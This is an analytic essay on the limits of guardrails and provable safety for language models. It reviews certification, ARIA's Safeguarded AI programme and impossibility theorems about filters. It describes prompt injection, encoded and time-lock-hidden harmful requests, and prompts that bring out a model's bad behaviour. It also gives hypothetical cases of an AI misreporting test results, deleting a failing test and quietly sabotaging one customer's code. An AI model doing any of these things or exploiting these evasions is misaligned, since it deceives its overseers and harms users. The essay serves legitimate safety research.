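The proportion of possible texts that a certificate covers is also a poor measure of protection. If the original request has 20 tokens, adding 20 more gives a prompt of 40, and there are 10²⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. The certificate covers only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them, but almost all the others are nonsense. A defence could cover every text but one and still fail if the exception were a harmful request that worked, while a defence that covered only a few thousand texts could stop most real attempts if people usually phrased their requests in those ways.

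We could instead weight each prompt by how often people send it. That would be a better measure for ordinary users, but an attacker can search for a rare exception and publish it, after which it is no longer rare.

Certificates for images also cover enormous numbers of inputs, but they are useful because they cover every change of a described kind. For prompts, the most useful set would be every text with the same meaning, and no known norm describes that set. Certifying larger numbers of edits doesn't steadily get closer to it either, because someone can replace every word of a request without changing its meaning, or reverse the meaning by adding "not".

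### Replies, conversations and actions

Schwinn and colleagues define robustness through the largest change in the output that any permitted change to the input can cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here C(x) is the set of permitted inputs, and d measures the difference between two outputs. For a classifier, we can set d to 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, so a certificate is a proof that δ* is 0.

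For a language model, f(x) is a probability distribution over replies. With the same vocabulary, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. We also lack a suitable d, because measures such as edit distance don't track meaning. "Take two tablets" and "Take ten tablets" differ by one word, while two polite refusals may have almost no words in common. Reducing each reply to "refused" or "complied", as SmoothLLM does, avoids this but leaves out what the model says when it complies.

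In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next input, and the user reads it before choosing what to write. The inputs a certificate has to cover therefore depend on the model's earlier outputs.

Actions can be easier to check than text. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Rando and colleagues observe that the attacker often has a clear aim, such as making the model send an unauthorised email, and that researchers can measure success directly. An ordinary program can enforce a precise rule such as "never send email to an address outside this list" by checking the address, without any proof about the neural network.

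The harm from sending an email may lie in its contents or in what the recipient does next. Similarly, a command that deletes a folder does little damage if there is a backup and a great deal if there isn't. The network outputs the same command in both cases, and the difference in damage depends on something outside the network.

A reader's comment on the online essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives a harder example. Suppose we want to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. Even a program that behaves as intended might trigger the bug through a series of normal, permitted requests, so we would need a description of every system the program could affect, including that system's bugs. This example involves only software, and the commenter expects biology to be much harder.

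### Deception and sabotage

Deception and sabotage depend on context and intent, so they are not input-output properties. Suppose a model writing code reports that all the tests passed when one failed. It may have misread the test log, or read it correctly and deliberately given a false report. The input and output are the same in both cases, so a proof about outputs can't distinguish them.

We can instead require that every report match the log, which a program can check. This catches mistakes and lies, but not a model that deletes the failing test and then truthfully reports that all the tests pass.

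Sabotage may be visible only as a pattern across many jobs. Suppose a model writes faulty code in 2% of jobs for most customers but in 10% of jobs for one customer, and each fault looks like an ordinary mistake. Comparing about 140 of that customer's jobs with about 140 from other customers would detect a difference this large about four times in five, but it wouldn't establish intent, because that customer's jobs might be harder. If the model sabotaged only one important job, there would be no pattern to detect.

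### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI that is at least as capable as people. They write that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies, escapes or invents biological weapons must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably meet them.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan doesn't depend on verifying large neural networks, which they consider too messy. They expect neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, and AI to turn these into ordinary programs with proofs. In proof-carrying code, an idea that goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis, each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware that runs only programs with a suitable proof.

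The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a complete checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of code. People can therefore use a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is necessary using Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

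This argument is weaker in practice than it sounds. A true property may have only proofs that are too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that the system has a flaw. The theorem also concerns a formal description of the system. If that description leaves out the radio signals that a chip emits, for example, a proof based on it doesn't rule out an attacker reading secrets from those signals. Tegmark and Omohundro call for precise models of hardware, but someone still has to show that those models are complete enough.

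Some proponents of provably safe AI want people, with help from AI, to decide what the specifications should require. They postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials. Even that specification doesn't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password, because the stolen credentials are valid.

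Dickson argues that the main obstacle is specifying and modelling the physical world, rather than producing proofs. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but it gave no guarantee about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

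Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Dickson replies that proving a new sequence harmless would mean predicting its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A buyer would also need to know that their machine matched the one in the proof.

AI has since become much better at finding mathematical proofs, which strengthens Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that it will be able to find the necessary ones. This progress doesn't address the objection from Dickson, who already expected AI to help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would help with models and specifications.

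### Proving the plan instead of the network

Omohundro answered in the comments on Dickson's essay that the proof should cover what an AI produces, such as a program, a design or a plan. The AI has to supply a proof with its plan and may carry out the plan only if a trusted checker accepts the proof, so nobody has to understand the network.

For example, suppose an AI plans the pumping for a water tank. The level is now 5 metres and must stay between 2 and 8. Customers draw between 0.8 and 1.2 metres of water an hour, and the AI proposes to pump in 1 metre an hour for ten hours. After t hours, the level is between

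5 − 0.2t and 5 + 0.2t

At the end of the plan, the water level is between 3 and 7 metres, so the plan is safe for every permitted pattern of demand. The checker needs only arithmetic, and the proof holds even if the AI is hostile. But it holds only if demand stays within the permitted limits. If a burst pipe raised the outflow to 2 metres an hour, the level would reach 2 metres after three hours and keep falling.

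Omohundro's proposal for DNA also replaces a hard property with a simple one. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences that a governing body had signed with a cryptographic key, and it would delete its keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would concern the signature, much as a proof about a language model's replies concerns the judge. People would still have to decide which sequences are harmful. This is more practical for DNA than for conversation, because experts can spend weeks on one sequence, while a chatbot has to answer new prompts within seconds.

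Omohundro notes that engineers already have detailed rules for building safe bridges. We could write these rules in a formal language and require an AI to prove that its design follows them. Another commenter objects that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, but argues that this is a reason to develop stronger formal models.

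The tank example has the same weakness. The proof rules out only what is on the list of things the plan must not do, so a hostile AI could keep the water level within its limits but switch the pump on and off so abruptly that a pipe bursts.

Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this has only "moved" the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

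Moving the problem can still help if the new version is easier to inspect. An engineer can compare the tank's demand limits with past records, but nobody can check billions of weights that way. A chatbot often has no separate plan to check because its reply is itself the action, and proving that the reply is harmless requires the missing function H.

In the same discussion, Omohundro describes the goal of protecting computers, hardware and other infrastructure from attacks by AI, which is narrower than proving that a complex AI always behaves safely. A commenter replies that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

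### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, as Ammann explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

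In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

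The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight funded cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but the existing projects continue, including one that models drug companies' supply chains. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, new teams can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified security products, which a separate team then attacks with AI tools. The programme ends in late 2027.

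Cybersecurity suits formal proof because it has some usable specifications and formal proof has worked there before. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, ran on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks. Proofs for large systems used to take too much human work, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of it.

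For systems that act in the world, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For example, if a power grid has a 0.10% chance of a blackout on a given day without a new controller, the specification might require that the controller never raise it above 0.11%. This works for a harm as clearly defined as a blackout, but it requires a trustworthy model of the grid.

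The revised plan accepts several of the critics' points. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. The open problems include deciding whose preferences should set the acceptable risk, and showing that a proof applies to the system someone is using, which was one of Dickson's objections. ARIA says it moved the programme towards software because of the speed of AI progress, so the move doesn't show that proofs about the physical world are impossible. But the programme will now provide less evidence on that question than ARIA originally planned.

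### Narrower objectives

Schwinn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety of language models into smaller, measurable problems. They would test each kind of harm separately, use open models so that others can repeat the results, and compare defences on shared benchmarks.

Here are some examples of what a narrower objective might look like.

| Broad aim | Narrower objective | What it leaves out |
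|---|---|---|
| Never help with a weapon | Refuse 500 listed requests, each with up to 20 added tokens | Reworded requests |
| Never deceive | Make every report of test results match the log | True but misleading reports |
| Never reveal secrets | Never write any of 1,000 listed passwords | Hints and coded versions |
| Never misuse email | Send only to listed addresses | Harmful messages to those addresses |

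Each objective in the middle column has a definite answer, though the first row requires deciding what counts as a refusal. A program can enforce the last two directly. Results on such problems are also easier to trust. With images, researchers could test an evaluation by removing all limits on the attacker. If the attack still failed, the evaluation was flawed. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks often fail even against undefended models and skilled people still do better. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak, so a proof is especially valuable where one is possible.

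Rando and colleagues also favour precise sub-problems for scientific work, though they accept that demonstrations of less well-defined attacks are useful when the potential harm is clear. They argue that if the field can't solve carefully limited problems, it has little hope of solving broader ones. This is their response to the view that researchers have rightly moved on from artificial problems to real ones.

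The narrow objectives are worth pursuing mainly because they are necessary for the broad ones. A model that gives instructions for a weapon after someone adds 20 tokens to the prompt has failed the broad objective too. But meeting a narrow objective doesn't guarantee the broad one, so a developer who has certified only the narrow objective should not advertise the broad one. Rando and colleagues similarly note that newer models may resist typical attacks better than their predecessors, but most still produce harmful content for an attacker who tries hard enough.

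## What impossibility theorems about guardrails prove

A guardrail is a rule or filter that limits what a model accepts or writes. Most models still produce harmful content under persistent attack, so nobody has built a fully reliable guardrail, but one might still be possible. Better definitions or narrower tasks might overcome some of the practical obstacles, whereas a limit proved by an impossibility theorem would be permanent. Several papers since 2023 claim to prove such a theorem, and what each theorem rules out depends on its assumptions.

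### Vassilev's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that any consistent list of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

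Vassilev uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the lengths of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Chaitin showed that no fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular text's shortest program is longer than a certain limit, even though this is true of nearly all long texts.

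To apply this to prompts, Vassilev writes Γ for the set of prompts that a policy blocks. If prompts can have any length, Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block. A checker is a program that accepts only correct proofs. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. For each prompt x in Γ, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
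2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many x.
3. Write a program that searches through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
4. This program is short, because writing the number n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020.
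5. If the program ever stopped, its 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that needs more than a million. It therefore never stops, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any x.

Some true statements about blocked prompts therefore have no proof the checker would accept. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy".

### The missing step

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of a program. A prompt evades a filter only if the filter lets it through, and the policy already blocks every x in the proof, since each comes from Γ.

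Suppose a filter blocks any prompt that contains the word "bomb", and someone sends ten million random letters followed by "bomb". Almost certainly, no million-bit program outputs this prompt, but the checker in the example can't prove that. The filter still blocks the prompt, because it only has to find one word.

To complete the argument, Vassilev would have to show that an unprovable statement of this kind always leads to a harmful prompt that the filter passes. Vassilev doesn't attempt this. The paper mentions a more relevant statement, that x is unacceptable under the policy, but the proof doesn't use it. If Γ is the set of prompts that a filter blocks, anyone can check that statement by running the filter on x.

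Vassilev also argues informally that language is endlessly ambiguous, while a policy has finitely many rules. For example, a request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, an academic or an attacker. This argument is a good reason to expect filters to make mistakes, but it doesn't prove that every filter must make them, since one rule can cover infinitely many prompts.

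The gap is clearest for a filter that blocks every prompt. Γ is then the set of all prompts, which is infinite, so the proof applies and some statements about program length remain unprovable, yet no prompt gets past the filter. Any correct theorem about evasion would have to require that the filter let useful prompts through, and Vassilev's does not.

Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, so Vassilev gives another theorem for finite sets of prompts. Its proof has two cases:

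- If short programs can output every blocked prompt, the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't prove the statement. But the theorem promises a true statement that has no proof, and this one is false.
- If the statement is true for some x, the earlier argument works only for checkers whose code is short compared with n. A finite set of prompts has only finitely many true statements of this kind, so a large enough checker could contain a list of them all. Nobody knows how to write that list, but it exists, so the theorem doesn't hold for every checker.

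A finite set of prompts also has a perfect filter in principle, once people agree which prompts are harmful. The filter is a list of the harmful prompts. Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern model. The list is therefore impossible to write in practice, but this limit doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

In its June 2026 announcement, NIST repeated the stronger conclusion, that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported this as a proven limit. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails in response, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The long record of broken defences is enough on its own to justify this advice. No one seems to have published a reply to the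 proof so far.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) applies Chaitin's idea to verification and attributes the limit to individual cases that contain more information than the verifier's formal system can describe. The verifier could still prove many other cases, just as smoothing certifies some inputs and abstains on the rest.

### Judging what a program will do

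Filters that must predict what a program will do face a real limit. Suppose a model writes programs, and a filter has to decide from the code alone whether each one is safe to run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and "opens the safe" if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared in November 2026.

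We can add "then open the safe" to the end of any computation. A filter that always judged correctly whether such a program would open the safe could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

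Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues used Rice's theorem in *LLM Censorship* (2023) to argue that no filter can reliably enforce rules about what programs do. They acknowledged that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models have limited input and output lengths.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a perfect filter as one that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They show that if a model can produce every finite text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a list of exceptions would make a filter with finitely many mistakes perfect.

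| Rule | Does a perfect filter exist? |
|---|---|
| Block texts that contain a phrase on a fixed list | Yes |
| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block programs that ever perform a named action | No |
| Block programs that perform it within a set number of steps | Yes, by running them for that long |
| Any precise rule, for texts up to a fixed length | Yes, but there may be no general method for building it |

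A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks fewer than one reply in a million, or any smaller share we choose. This filter passes only a finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly all use. As with the perfect filters for short texts, proving that this filter exists doesn't give us a way to build it.

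Pérez-Acle also found, in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, that the difficult cases are adversarial rather than typical. A time limit makes every rule checkable, since the filter can run a program until the limit. But a filter that is always right must use nearly all of that time on at least one program, so checking can take nearly as long as running the program.

Another of Pérez-Acle's results concerns rulebooks that never approve an unsafe program. If such a rulebook is n bits long, it fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. The guaranteed mistake is therefore blocking a safe program, whereas in NIST's reading of Vassilev, it is letting a harmful prompt through.

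All these limits apply to filters that must handle every program. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) stresses that individual cases can still be solvable. For example, a particular program can have a simple proof of safety. Predicting what the program will do may also be unnecessary. If "open the safe" is a named action and every action has to pass through a monitor, the monitor can stop any program that is about to perform it.

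Amer and colleagues prove a similar limit for messages that lead a reader to do harm. Their proof assumes a reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

### Replies in code

Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem that does cover replies of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can put its reply into any reversible code that the user describes.
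- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.
- The filter examines only the reply, without information about which codes the user knows.

Suppose a rule forbids text y and permits text z. Some encoding turns y into z, so a user who receives z might decode it as y, and the filter has to block z too. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so if the rule forbids even one text, the filter must block every text.

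The result depends heavily on the second assumption, which makes almost any text potentially harmful. "The weather is fine" could stand for instructions to build a weapon, but a user whose codebook contains those instructions doesn't need the model. Amer and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating a rule as a fixed set of texts, regardless of who reads them.

Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover filters that also examine the prompt, and they leave out filters that use the model's internal calculations. They also describe a system that allows only a short list of approved prompts and replies. People could check every combination, but a model restricted this way would be little more than a lookup table.

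### Bringing out rare behaviour

In principle, a developer could accept some harmful replies if they were rare enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an attacker can make rare behaviour common by choosing the right prompt. They describe the model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model assigns to a text. P₋ is a badly behaved component of the model, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that a perfect scoring function rates behaviour from −1 to 1. After every prompt, the bad component must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number. Its sentences must also continue to differ from the good component's by more than β on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

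The attack is a prompt made of sentences typical of the bad component. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that component by a factor of about e^β, in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average score below γ + ε:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, this gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 to the length. Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 for Llama models on behaviours such as agreeableness.

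To test the theory, researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave disagreeably and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original began to behave the same way after a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. The trained copy was a stand-in for the theory's bad component, since nobody knows how to extract a real one.

The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. If a system ignores its prompt and gives a harmful reply at random once in a million times, no prompt can make harmful replies more likely, because there is no separate bad component to bring out. Emde and colleagues' domain certificate also holds for every prompt.

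Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory, since a better-behaved model needs a longer attack. However, their formula gives a length that is always enough for an attack to succeed, so a shorter attack might also work. They also leave out methods that adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs.

### Filters weaker than the model

Developers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no such filter on prompts can work. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

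For example, squaring 3 ten times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. Then 3⁴ is 81, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are enormous and there are far more squarings, anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one at a time.

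In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

The theorem requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything. A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts must also accept about 99% of the hidden attacks, because otherwise it could tell the two apart.

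But Ball and colleagues build the model specifically to find and obey these hidden requests, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model. They acknowledge that the construction is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which attackers stole over $60 million. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that any existing model works this way.

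A related theorem shows that even a filter that runs longer than the model can fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key. For filters on replies, Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the measure of harm, so that a reply counts as harmful because of its hidden message. They also prove that a filter that rewrites each prompt fails if the hidden message can survive the permitted edits.

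Ball and colleagues' theorems show that no filter outside a model's internals works for every possible model. They don't rule out a good filter for a particular model, or one that uses the model's weights, so they don't support the paper's broader conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe. The result matters most to a company that relies on someone else's model and can't inspect it, because the supplier could have built in a hidden mechanism of this kind.
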